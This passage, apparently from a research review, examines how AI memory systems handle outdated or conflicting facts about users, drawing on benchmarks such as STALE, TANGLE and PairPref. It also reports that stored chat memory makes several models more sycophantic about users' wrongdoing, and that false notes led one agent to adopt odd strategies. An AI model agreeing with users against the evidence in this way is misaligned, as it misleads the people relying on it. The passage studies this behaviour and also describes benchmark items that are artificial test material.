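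Google's researchers describe a worse form of the problem as "context poisoning". The agent, which was playing Pokémon, kept a list of goals and a summary of its progress. When a false statement got into several parts of these notes, undoing it could take a very long time. An agent checking a goal against its summary may find the same false claim there and treat it as confirmation, although both came from one mistake. Poisoned notes could also lead the agent to adopt odd strategies, such as deliberately letting all its Pokémon faint.

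In a more recent case, Zhang and colleagues found that one entry in an agent's notes for WebShop, a simulated online store, made the agent more likely to keep clicking through to the next page of results when it should have bought something. After they deleted that entry, the agent completed more purchases.

Similarly, when Cloos and colleagues removed a false belief that an agent had acquired during its 30 hours on the island, the agent performed better in later tests. In both cases, people found and removed the bad note.

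Another of the island agents corrected itself. It had recorded as a fact that it could not place the island's rock, and it carried that note from session to session. Then it happened to try again at a greater height, and the rock stayed in place. Soon afterwards it discovered that the thrown rock produced new cubes if it landed hard enough, so the agent could build things that the original twelve cubes would not have allowed. A dream that searched the notes for contradictions would probably have kept the old entry, because nothing in the store contradicted it until that second attempt.

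## Benchmarks in which a stored fact has gone out of date

Reports of long agent runs can't show what share of conflicts an agent misses, because nobody knows how many occurred. Researchers therefore plant conflicts themselves. They write a chat history in which a user says one thing early on and something incompatible later, then give it to a model or memory system and ask a question whose right answer depends on the later statement.

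### Open contradictions

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about simulated chats between a user and an assistant. Some concern "knowledge updates", where a detail of the user's life changes between sessions. The user mentions such details in passing, for example by asking about car insurance after buying a car. Unrelated sessions lengthen the history to about 115,000 tokens, or 1.5 million in the harder version.

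In August 2024 the team tried 97 of the questions, of several kinds, on ChatGPT's memory feature, typing in short histories of three to six sessions. With GPT-4o as its model, ChatGPT answered 58% correctly. GPT-4o answered 92% when it had the whole history in its context window. ChatGPT usually saved a detail soon after the user gave it, but often altered it later while compressing its memories. (OpenAI has since replaced that memory system, so the scores are of historical interest.)

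A high score on the update questions would be weak evidence for the integration view, because an answer passes if it gives the new value, even if it doesn't mention the old one. An assistant that says the user has moved from Leeds to York has evidently compared two statements, but it gets the same mark as one that says only "York" and may never have retrieved the statement about Leeds.

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) uses more explicit contradictions. In the conflict tasks of its benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, a system receives a numbered list of facts in which a false, rewritten version of a fact follows the true one. According to the prompt, higher-numbered facts are newer and the newest version counts. Some questions require a single fact, such as the country where a tool was created, while others require combining several,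 for example to find where a person's spouse died.

A program can follow that rule without any language model. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) presents one that splits each statement into a subject, a relation and a value, keeps only the last value, and looks up the answer. It got 80.25% of the 800 questions right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the whole list in its context window, got 75.0%. On the longest list, of about 262,000 tokens, the program scored 88% on single facts and 36% on chains, compared with published scores of 78% and 28% for GPT-5-mini.

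So these tasks measure how well a system keeps track of a long list, which is useful but doesn't require judging which statement to believe, because the prompt already specifies that. Even keeping track is hard for some systems. Pakhomov and Nijkamp built a retrieval agent on GPT-4o-mini, and on the 496 questions for which it had every statement the program used in its context, it answered only 262 correctly.

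Scores on chains are also low because the official answers to 67 questions depend on statements that later ones replaced. One chain leads to the capital of India, which the list first gives as New Delhi and later as Grosseto, an Italian town. The official answer is still New Delhi, so a system that follows the prompt is marked wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.4% on these 67 questions and 84.7% on those the program solved. Such questions make up a third of the chains on the longest list, though Pakhomov and Nijkamp do not call the official answers wrong.

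*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used dialogues instead of lists. It simulated 12 users with about 52 sessions each, and included similar facts about the users' friends and relatives as distractions. Six memory systems correctly answered between 12% and 50% of the questions about details that had changed. The best of them, LangMem, recognised that a detail had changed and which version came first only 36% of the time, so it probably gave some correct answers without recognising the change. Another system, Memobase, showed a wider gap when a later statement was false and should not have replaced the old fact. It gave the right answer 42% of the time but recognised the contradiction only 7% of the time.

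### Conflicts that nobody states

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios built around implicit conflicts, in which new information makes a stored fact out of date but the user doesn't point this out. For example, a user who said in spring that she cycles to work may later ask how to recover from a broken leg. She is unlikely to add that the assistant should now disregard what she said about cycling.

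Their definition has two conditions. Suppose an early message $m_o$ supports the belief $v_o(a)$ that some attribute $a$ of the user, such as her way of getting to work, has a certain value. A later message $m_n$ must make that belief false, given common knowledge $\mathcal{K}$:

$$m_n \models_{\mathcal{K}} \neg v_o(a)$$

The second condition is that no message after $m_o$ may openly deny the belief, correct it or mark it as outdated. "The doctor wants this cast on for six more weeks" meets both conditions, but "I no longer cycle" would fail the second.

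Half the scenarios contain a same-attribute conflict, in which both messages concern the same fact about the user. For example, a user says she lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The other half contain a propagated conflict, in which the later message changes one attribute and thereby makes an old belief about another attribute false. The broken leg changes the user's health, which rules out riding the bike. Unlike Doyle's truth maintenance system, a chat history doesn't record what each conclusion depends on, so a model has to infer from general knowledge that a broken leg prevents cycling.

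A stored belief that a benchmark treats as false is sometimes only doubtful. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user has grown used to the pace of life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. They treat this as showing that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might be on holiday in Arizona, so a sensible assistant would ask whether they had moved. The grading partly allows for this, because an assistant passes on a direct question if it acknowledges that the old belief may no longer hold.

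Language models wrote the messages and expanded each into a short conversation, and at least one researcher reviewed every scenario. Chao and colleagues then combined the two conversations with 48 filler sessions from LongMemEval to make a history of 50 sessions and roughly 150,000 tokens. They removed filler that contradicted or added to the planted facts, so each history contains one intended conflict and one message that creates it.

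### Three questions about a cyclist

Each scenario has three questions, for a total of 1,200. In the worked example, a user says early on that they love their daily ten-mile bike ride to the office. Later they complain that the doctor wants their leg in a cast for at least six more weeks.

- **The direct question** is whether the user still commutes by bike. An answer passes if it recognises that this has probably stopped. Chao and colleagues call the ability "state resolution".
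- **The loaded question** presupposes the old fact: since the user enjoys their daily bike commute, can the assistant recommend a new scenic route for tomorrow? To pass, the answer has to challenge the premise or take account of the cast. This is "premise resistance".
- **The everyday request** mentions neither the bike nor the leg. The user has to attend a meeting at the office tomorrow morning and wants to know the best way to get there. Suggesting a taxi passes. Suggesting the bike fails, and so does an answer too vague to be of use. The name for this is "implicit policy adaptation".

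These test different steps from conflict to integration. The direct question names the belief in doubt, so it is almost a request to check it. The loaded question gives no such prompt. An assistant choosing a scenic route can overlook a fact it has stored, much as Egan's friend overlooked a power cut when going upstairs to use a desktop computer.

The everyday request tests whether the change reaches a new context, but an assistant can pass it without reconciling the new entry with the old one. If a search for the user's travel habits returns only the entry about the cast, the assistant suggests a taxi while the entry about cycling stays unchanged in the store. A system may therefore do better on everyday requests than on direct questions, as LiCoMemory did on same-attribute conflicts (22.5% against 15.5%).

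A good memory system would mark the cycling habit as suspended until the cast comes off rather than delete it, because the user presumably hopes to ride again in two months. Chao and colleagues dated the questions so that the new situation should still apply.

An answer only has to show awareness of the cast to pass. The loaded question is the newest message, so an assistant that reads "since the user enjoys their daily 10-mile bike commute" might infer that the leg has healed, especially if it always trusts the latest statement. But even then, an assistant that had noticed the conflict would have little reason not to mention the cast.

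### How models and memory systems scored

The table gives the percentage of answers that passed for six of the systems Chao and colleagues tested. The first four are plain models, which had the history in their context windows and no separate memory store. LightMem and Mem0 are memory frameworks, software that extracts facts from conversations, stores them and retrieves them for a model.

| System | Direct: same attribute | Direct: propagated | Loaded: same attribute | Loaded: propagated | Everyday: same attribute | Everyday: propagated | Overall |
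|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best plain model by a wide margin. On same-attribute conflicts it passed 92% of direct questions and 30% of loaded ones. So in at least 62% of those scenarios, it recognised the change when someone asked about it but went along with the old fact when someone assumed it, even though the history was identical. This is close to what the extra-store view predicts for a user who asks about the same matter in two wordings.

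Retrieval can't explain these failures, because a plain model had both conversations in its context window for every question. It could still overlook one of them among 150,000 tokens. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that their scores reflect how well a model reads long contexts and follows instructions, as well as how it handles conflicts. Differences in those first two abilities may account for part of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

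Propagated conflicts were harder for nearly every system. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 92% to 69% on direct questions and from 71% to 55% on everyday requests. Ding and colleagues described a similar pattern in memory stores, where a system replaces one fact but seldom re-examines what depended on it.

Adding a memory framework helped little. Chao and colleagues tested five existing frameworks with GPT-4o-mini. LightMem scored 17.8% overall and the other four scored between 5.1% and 8.3%, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone. The comparison slightly favors the model alone, because the full history doesn't fit in its context window and the researchers cut some filler sessions but always kept the two that mattered.

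The same frameworks might do much better with a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. But the model can't be the whole problem, because the team's own prototype, CUPMEM, scored 68.0% with it. CUPMEM reviews old entries when new evidence arrives.

### Where LightMem lost the conflict

Chao and colleagues examined where LightMem, the strongest of the five existing frameworks, went wrong. When new evidence arrives, LightMem retrieves similar older entries and decides whether to update them. In 60.5% of cases, the top three entries it retrieved included the old evidence, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries for updating. If each case involved one old entry, LightMem flagged about 2% of the planted conflicts ($0.605 \times 0.033 \approx 0.02$) when the new evidence arrived.

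The old and new entries then sat side by side in the store, and LightMem retrieved up to 20 entries for each question:

| | Direct | Loaded | Everyday |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence among the entries retrieved | 77.5% | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Old evidence ranked first | 88.2% | 84.5% | 25.5% |
| Answer failed although the new evidence was there | 56.1% | 99.0% | 78.6% |

The old evidence usually ranked first for direct and loaded questions because those questions used the same words. Everyday requests don't mention the old fact, and the old evidence ranked first for only a quarter of them. Most answers to everyday requests failed anyway, so better ranking alone would not have fixed them.

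In one scenario, a user who had lived in Seattle for years later described settling into a new place in Austin. When asked directly, LightMem answered that the user had moved to Austin. When asked for Seattle neighbourhood resources, it began with advice about Seattle. The highest-ranked entry about Austin was tenth on the list it had retrieved. Nothing in the store changed between the two questions, so LightMem's behaviour fits an access table like Elga and Rayo's, with Austin in one row and Seattle in another.

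LightMem did better in another scenario. A user who saw friends on two evenings a week started working night shifts, which usually left one evening free. When asked whether the user could commit to sessions every Tuesday and Thursday, LightMem advised against it, although the old entry still ranked first. It failed the loaded question, a request to schedule two evenings with friends, even though its answer mentioned the night shifts.

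*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that the same framework, LightMem, often failed at an earlier stage, when retrieving memories. On questions for which a newer memory had replaced an older one, LightMem with the small model Qwen3-8B retrieved only the old memory in about 71% of valid cases. Its accuracy in those cases was about 12%. In the other test, LightMem often had both memories but still treated the old one as current. In *MemSyco-Bench*, following up with "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy on questions about replaced memories in every set-up tested.

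### What the models attended to

A model might reconcile two statements as it reads the later one, or only when a question makes them relevant. To look for signs of either, Chao and colleagues measured attention in two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model, while processing one token, draws information from earlier tokens. It assigns each earlier token a weight. For two stretches of text $X$ and $Y$, the researchers calculated

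$$s(X \to Y) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{y \in Y} w(x, y)$$

Here $|X|$ is the number of tokens in $X$, and $w(x, y)$ is the weight that token $x$ gives to token $y$ in one of the model's layers, the successive stages in which it processes text. Each layer has several attention heads, which assign their own weights, and $w$ is the average of those weights. The result is the share of attention that an average token in $X$ gives to all of $Y$. As a baseline, the team made the same calculation for a neighbouring session unrelated to the conflict.

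The models drew on both relevant sessions well above the baseline when processing the question. But when processing the new session, they drew on the old one hardly more than on its neighbour. They therefore showed little sign of having connected the two statements before reaching the question.

The researchers also compared how much attention the question gave to each session:

$$r = \frac{s(\text{question} \to \text{new session})}{s(\text{question} \to \text{old session})}$$

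If, for an average token in the question, 6% of attention went to the new session and 4% to the old one, the ratio would be 1.5. Correct answers tended to have higher ratios, especially in the middle layers.

The study measured attention weights but didn't change them to see whether the answers changed, so it can't show that attention to the wrong session caused the models' failures. A vivid message about a broken leg might both receive more attention and be easier to reason about, in which case the ratio would rise with accuracy without causing it. The samples were small, at up to 20 scenarios per group, and attention weights don't fully determine what a model writes.

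The link between the two sessions may also look weak because the measure averages over every token in the new session. If the word "cast" drew strongly on "bike" and the other few hundred words did not, the average would barely change. The finding fits a model that ignores conflicts until it is asked a question, but a model that connected the conflicting facts through a few words could produce similar figures.

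### Remembering a preference and acting on it

Failures on the everyday request may be unrelated to the conflict between old and new facts. An assistant that ignores a user's broken leg when it plans a journey might ignore any fact about the user that the request doesn't mention. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested this with preferences that never changed.

They took 1,000 preferences and personal details from 50 simulated users and tested each one twice, in separate sessions. For a user with a pollen allergy, the recall question was "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The matching task was to suggest a place and a packing list for a spring picnic. An answer to the task passed if it reflected the allergy better than an answer from the same model without any memory. The share of remembered preferences that a system also acted on is then

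$$\text{utilisation} = \frac{N_{\text{recalled and acted on}}}{N_{\text{recalled}}}$$

The best of the 16 systems, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the whole history in its context window, acted on only about two-thirds of what it could recall, and GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3%. So much of the difficulty with everyday requests in STALE could arise without any conflict.

Memory frameworks helped a good deal here. Adding Mem0 to GPT-4o-mini raised utilisation from 16.3% to 54.6%, yet on STALE the same pairing scored slightly below GPT-4o-mini alone. The tests differ in many ways, so the comparison is rough, but the results are what one would expect if Mem0 were good at giving the model short facts and poor at working out which of them still held.

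Feng and colleagues examined 722 cases in which Mem0 could recall something but failed to act on it, giving the model progressively more help to find out why. In 30.7% of cases, the model succeeded once it had the original conversation, so retrieval had caused those failures. In another 53.0%, it succeeded only once the preference was stated explicitly, as in "This user has a pollen allergy". It still failed in the remaining 16.2%. Converting conversations into plain statements when saving them might therefore prevent many failures, but some would remain.

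Results also depended on how the user had mentioned the preference. Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 99.3% of preferences that users had stated outright, but only 49.0% of those that came up incidentally, such as in an email the user wanted polished. It recalled 80.4% of those that the user never stated but that the conversation revolved around. Systems acted least often on health information, where a mistake could do the most harm.

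### Synthetic users and model judges

The histories in STALE were not written by real users. Each contains one sudden change surrounded by conversations on unrelated subjects. A real user who cycled to work until she was injured might mention punctures, showers and bike lights over several months, making the old belief harder to replace, but later talk of crutches and physiotherapy would make the change easier to notice. It is therefore hard to say whether real histories would produce higher or lower scores.

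Chao and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to grade the answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the questions. This might have favoured Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came top among the plain models, but a biased judge could hardly account for its 40-point lead over GPT-5.4. The team also graded 240 answers from these two models by hand, and the automatic judge agreed with them 95.8% of the time, with similar figures for both models.

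Most of the judge's errors came from being too strict. On everyday requests, it rejected about a sixth of the answers that people accepted, so the true scores on those requests are probably somewhat higher.

The plain models date from early 2026 or before, and OpenAI and Google have since released more capable ones, which may well score higher overall. The gap between direct and loaded questions is more informative about integration than the total score, because a model could get better at answering both kinds and still use different facts depending on the wording.

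The planted conflicts in these dialogues all concern the user's life, never two pieces of the assistant's own advice. Wu and colleagues did write questions about things the assistant had said, but left them out when they tested ChatGPT because its memory stored nothing the assistant had said. The cyclist broke a leg between sessions, so the system should go by the later message. Nothing about the user changed between the March and May advice on magnesium, so a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence of how a system would handle that conflict.

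## Tests in which conflicting memories may both be right

The cyclist in STALE has stopped riding, so it would be wrong for an assistant to keep suggesting the bike. Other conflicts in a user's history have no single right answer, and an assistant that chose one entry would lose true information.

### Conflicts without a winner

- **Preferences can depend on the situation.** Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, describe a researcher who keeps to classical methods when writing with one colleague and welcomes computational ones when writing with another.
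- **People can be ambivalent.** Someone who finds strict spending rules exhausting and overspends without them may alternate between the two for years.
- **Sources can disagree when nobody knows which has more authority.** A bank clerk and a printed statement may describe the same account differently.
- **Opinions can change gradually.** A user may cool towards a treatment over ten sessions without contradicting in any of them what she said in the one before.

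A conflict is irreducible if the stored evidence doesn't determine which entry applies to the current request. Both entries may be true, as with the researcher's two preferences, or only one may be, as with the status of the bank account. An assistant can keep both preferences permanently, but it should keep both claims about the account only until someone checks the status.

### Blunt at work, gentle on fiction

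Suppose a user shares a budget proposal in February and tells her assistant to be blunt. In April she shares the first draft of a short story and asks the assistant to be gentle. The memory store now holds "prefers direct feedback" and "prefers gentle feedback". In June she sends a sales report, a new chapter and a speech for a colleague's retirement party.

| How the assistant handles the conflict | Sales report | New chapter | Retirement speech |
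|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the newest entry | Gentle, so she may miss a serious error | Gentle, as she wants | Gentle, which may be wrong |
| Averages the two | Softer than she wants | Harsher than she wants | In between, which may be wrong |
| Asks every time | Direct, after a question | Gentle, after a question | Whatever she answers |
| Keeps both with their conditions | Direct | Gentle | Asks, because neither condition clearly applies |

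Averaging the two entries does worst, because it produces a tone she has never asked for. Asking her is safe but soon becomes tiresome if the assistant doesn't save her answers. Keeping both entries, each with the conditions under which it applies, works best, provided those conditions are right.

Two entries aren't enough to establish when the user wants gentle comments. She may want them on fiction, on first drafts of anything, or only during a bad week in April. If the store records the circumstances ("asked for gentle comments on the first draft of a story") rather than only "gentle on fiction", the assistant can correct its guess later.

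### How TANGLE makes a conflict irreducible

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, present TANGLE, a benchmark of 541 conflicts in the lives of 40 invented people. In 193 cases a preference depends on the situation, in 121 a behaviour keeps reversing, and in 227 sources disagree. For the situation-dependent cases, each memory $m_i$ states a preference that holds only in some set of contexts $C_i$:

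$$m_i \text{ holds} \iff c \in C_i$$

The sets don't overlap, and the user's request leaves out the context $c$, so no single preference follows from the memories.

One of the invented people, Greg, fights wildfires. He usually avoids alcohol from Sunday to Thursday and drinks moderately on Fridays and Saturdays. But he drinks on a Wednesday when he has Thursday off, and refuses a drink on a Friday before an early equipment check. His choice depends on whether he has duties the next day. When he asks for general advice about drinking, a good assistant states that condition or asks about the next day's roster. One that had learned only the weekday pattern would tell him that Friday nights are fine.

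Ethan, a retired accountant, has tried three times to record every expense. He stopped after about three weeks, then two weeks, then ten days, and after the first two attempts he went back to checking his bank balance once a week. If he asks for a budgeting system, telling him to log every purchase would repeat a plan he has abandoned sooner each time. Yang and colleagues would have the assistant point out the pattern, ask what made logging a burden, and suggest a small experiment.

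Two bank employees have told Amina, a grocery store owner, that her account is a business account, but a printed summary lists it as personal. It is better to get written confirmation from the bank than to count sources, which would favour the employees.

Amina's case differs from those in an earlier benchmark from *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026), where every question has a fixed answer and a system may decline to answer. The best language model declined fewer than 5% of questions and got 71.0% of the rest right. Without the option to decline, the best score from a language model was 70.0%, so the models gained little from being able to decline.

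### What counts as a good response

Since TANGLE has no answer key, two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, separately graded each response from 0 to 4 on five abilities:

1. noticing the conflict;
2. explaining it from the evidence;
3. showing no more confidence than the evidence allows;
4. asking for the missing information;
5. making no claims about the user that the memories don't support.

Two people scored a reference set on the same scales. Their scores were identical 59.1% of the time and within one point of each other 85.8% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

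The fourth scale is also questionable because a response that asks no questions scores 0 on it, even if it gives correct advice for every situation. For example, "drink moderately if you're off the next day, otherwise don't" would be a complete answer for Greg, but it could earn at most 16 points out of 20.

### Noticing a conflict and acting on it

Yang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and GPT-4o. The models first received the relevant memories directly, mixed with six distractors about the same area of life. None averaged 15 points out of 20. The mean scores across the models were:

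| Kind of conflict | Graded by GPT-5.4 | Graded by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference depends on the situation | 14.79 | 14.96 |
| Sources disagree | 11.92 | 11.58 |
| Behaviour keeps reversing | 10.81 | 10.14 |

The models were fairly good at noticing conflicts, even though the requests didn't hint at any. In a subset of 60 cases, their noticing scored an average of 3.3 out of 4 when graded by GPT-5.4 and 3.0 when graded by Claude Opus 4.7. This is some of the better evidence for the integration view, because noticing a conflict without a prompt is the third of the five steps. However, the models had only about 15 short memories to read, and roughly half of them were relevant to the conflict. In STALE, only two of the 50 conversations were relevant.

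The five systems were worse at deciding what to do about a conflict, and all scored lowest on asking for missing information. When a behaviour kept reversing, as Ethan's did, they scored 3.5 out of 4 for describing the history accurately but about 1 or less for confidence. Their answers acknowledged that he had given up several times but still recommended a plan as if he would keep to it.

The same team then turned the memories into 2,580 conversations and had four memory systems extract memories from them. The memories retrieved still showed the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases for Letta, 69.1% for Mem0, 47.0% for A-mem and 46.2% for MemOS. In one case, Mem0 retrieved a man's current preference for walking alone and not tracking his walks, but not the earlier periods when he had used a shared app and a log on the fridge. A model that sees only the current preference can give sensible advice,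 but it has no sign that the preference may not last.

Simple rules for settling conflicts also did badly. Majority voting produced a tie in 28.0% of the situation-dependent cases. Yang and colleagues had more success when they made the model choose an action before writing its response: commit, give conditional advice, ask, verify, defer, or suggest a reversible trial. Claude Sonnet 5 chose a trial in 68% of cases of reversing behaviour and verification in 74% of source conflicts, without being told which kind of case it faced. Its responses improved, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's changed little overall.

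### When the request states the situation

An assistant that keeps both preferences still has to apply the right one. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 1,227 pairs of situations. In each pair, the user's preference and request are the same, but the assistant should follow the preference in only one situation.

One user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market. In one situation she can afford it, and in the other her wristband has only enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn. When Claude Opus 5 chose from four prepared replies, it chose correctly in both situations. But when it wrote its own reply to the second, it told her to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop.

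Across eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, both written answers were right in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. The models relied on the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of pairs. The test is strict, because a pair fails if the model relies on the preference in the wrong situation, even implicitly. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers such as "choose X if alone, but Y if with company", which TANGLE would reward. Both policies make sense, because a conditional answer is helpful when the assistant doesn't know the situation but evasive when the user has just described it.

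Preferences about style spread in a similar way. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, asked models to write formal messages for users who liked jokes, emojis or nicknames. One loan application greeted the bank officer with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Gemini 3 Pro applied 86.48% of the preferences it should have left out, and GPT-5.2 applied 40.95%. An instruction to use only suitable preferences cut Gemini's figure to 12.80%, and it still applied 84.87% of the suitable ones. So the model could usually tell which preferences fitted the recipient, but didn't act on the difference by default. (In PairPref, a stricter instruction helped more with choosing replies than with writing them.)

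Some models seem to treat a preference that applies in another situation as outdated. In *CUPID*, a user's earlier sessions either show an opposite preference in a different context or show that the user has changed their mind. Nine of ten models did better when the user had changed their mind. GPT-4o scored 48.4 out of 100 on those histories and 38.3 on histories with two contexts. Kim and colleagues found that the models favoured recent sessions, which helps when a preference has changed but hurts when it depends on context. Those models are now old, but *PairPref* suggests that newer ones still struggle with context. In *VehicleMemBench* (2026), a test of assistants in cars, tasks that depended on conditions such as the weather or the time of day were also the hardest category for nearly all the memory systems.

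### Changes of mind and drift

An assistant should follow a user who changes her opinion after reading a new trial, but it should not talk her into a new opinion by agreeing with her a little more each week. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) calls the first kind of change "revision" and the second "drift", and tries to measure them separately.

The 2,400 histories have 10 to 50 sessions each and cover health, politics, personal values and products. In any session the user may keep an opinion, change it because of evidence, contradict an earlier position, or face conversational pressure without new evidence. Human annotators rated the user's stance after each session from −1 to 1 on several questions, and the models had to predict those ratings.

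For a single question, the accuracy of a prediction after new evidence is roughly

$$1 - \frac{|\hat{b}_t - b_t|}{|b_{t-1} - b_t|}$$

where $b_t$ is the user's actual stance after session $t$ and $\hat{b}_t$ is the prediction. If a user moves from 0.6 to −0.2 and the model predicts 0, the error is 0.2 on a change of 0.8, so the model scores 0.75.

A second measure, evidence sensitivity, is the share of evidence sessions in which the prediction moved noticeably, minus the share of pressure sessions in which it did. The table compares models that saw only the current session with the same models after retrieval had added five earlier ones:

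| Model | Revision accuracy | Drift score | Evidence sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 → 0.83 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.38 → 0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.51 → 0.63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.66 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.74 | 0.44 → 0.58 |

Myakala and colleagues conclude that models face a trade-off between following real changes and resisting drift, and that retrieval helps only with the first. The drift score is too flawed to support this conclusion. It equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes in stance during pressure sessions. The cosine is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction, so if the user's stance moved even slightly, a model that predicted the movement perfectly would score close to 0, the worst mark. The formula may therefore make accurate models look prone to drift.

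The histories were also written in advance, so nothing a tested model said could affect them, and the benchmark can't show that the model would nudge real users.

GPT-4o scored 0.74 for acknowledging and reconciling contradictions with earlier sessions even when it couldn't see those sessions. Either the users' messages often revealed the old position or the graders were generous. Retrieval raised the score only to 0.81.

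The gains in evidence sensitivity are more believable and suggest that access to past sessions helps a model distinguish evidence from pressure. But all seven models date from 2024, and the measure does not account for whether a prediction moved in the right direction.

### Kept apart or never compared

Two memory stores can each contain opposite entries about how a user wants feedback, but for different reasons. One system might have integrated the user's preferences by comparing the entries and recording when each applies. The other might have saved one entry in February and the other in April without ever comparing them, as the extra-store view predicts.

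Their answers may not show the difference. If the user keeps her work and her fiction in separate projects, the second system gets the tone right in both because it never retrieves the wrong entry. Even without separate projects, a capable model could read both raw entries in June and work out the condition then. This read-time resolution would count as integration for that one answer. But if the model doesn't save the condition, it has to work it out again next time, and different wording could lead it to a different condition.

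None of these benchmarks can reliably tell the two stores apart. *PairPref*, *BenchPreS* and the first part of TANGLE supply the preferences in the prompt. TANGLE also requires that no single memory state the conclusion, which rules out the kind of entry a system would store after comparing the others. Its tests of memory systems check whether the retrieved memories show the conflict, so a system that copied every conversation word for word and retrieved the right passages would pass without having compared them. Tao and colleagues score retrieval separately from answers, including for preferences that depend on conditions, but a system can also find the right entry without having compared it with the conflicting one.

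The benchmarks can detect when a model fails to use a condition that was available to it. If a model has both entries and the situation in its context window and still applies the wrong preference, it hasn't integrated them for that answer, whatever the memory store contains.

A researcher could test the store itself by inspecting it after the April session, before any new request gives the model a reason to compare the entries. Another test would be to have the user correct a preference, for example by asking in September for blunt comments on her fiction too. A system that had recorded which preference applied to work and which to fiction should change the one for fiction and leave the one for work alone. A system that had never compared the entries might just add another "prefers direct feedback", and the April entry could still lead it to give gentle comments on her next story.

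## Experiments comparing answers with and without memory

An assistant with memory can reasonably adapt its tone to each user, but it should tell every user that adenine pairs with thymine in DNA. To test whether memory changes only what it should, researchers ask the same model the same question several times and vary the user history it is given.

In the basic design, the model answers the same question once with no record of earlier chats, once with their full transcript in its context window, and once with a profile or list of facts extracted from them. The weights also stay the same, so a consistent difference between the answers must come from the added text. The extract contains nothing about the user that the transcript lacks, so if these two lead to different answers, the cause is what the extraction left out or how it presented the rest.

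In these experiments, the conflict is usually between a user's belief and what the model would say without memory. If the integration view is right, the model should weigh the two and keep its own answer when the user is wrong. If the extra-store view is right, the answer should depend on whether the user's belief is in the context window.

### Advice for 38 students

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Jain, Park and colleagues asked 38 students at US colleges to use a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. Each student had one continuous conversation with it, averaging 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then gave these conversations to five models, along with ten personal dilemmas that the students had never raised.

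The ten dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. The table shows each model's sycophancy rate without context and the change, in percentage points, when the model was given a student's chats or a memory profile written from those chats.

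| Model | No context | With the chats | With a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

(The changes are regression estimates for one reference group of students, but gender and political views made no significant difference.)

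For three of the models, a profile had a much larger effect than the chats it summarised. The profile's contents may not be the cause, because Jain and colleagues supplied the profile together with an instruction to personalise the answer and didn't test the two separately. Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern, though the researchers excluded the 38% of the students' chats for which it produced gibberish. GPT-5.1 showed neither effect, so memory doesn't make every model more agreeable.

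Some of the increase did not depend on the user's own chats. As a control, the team filled the context window with unrelated, computer-generated conversations about facts and writing tasks. Sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT-4.1 Mini. Most of Gemini's 12-point rise with real chats might therefore have occurred with anyone's chats.

### How a correction disappears

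In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) used 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas with two options each, all with an answer key. For every question, a language model generated a misconception that would lead someone to a particular wrong answer. Two models then simulated a short chat in which a user asserted the misconception and an assistant politely corrected it. In the standard version, the user did not accept the correction.

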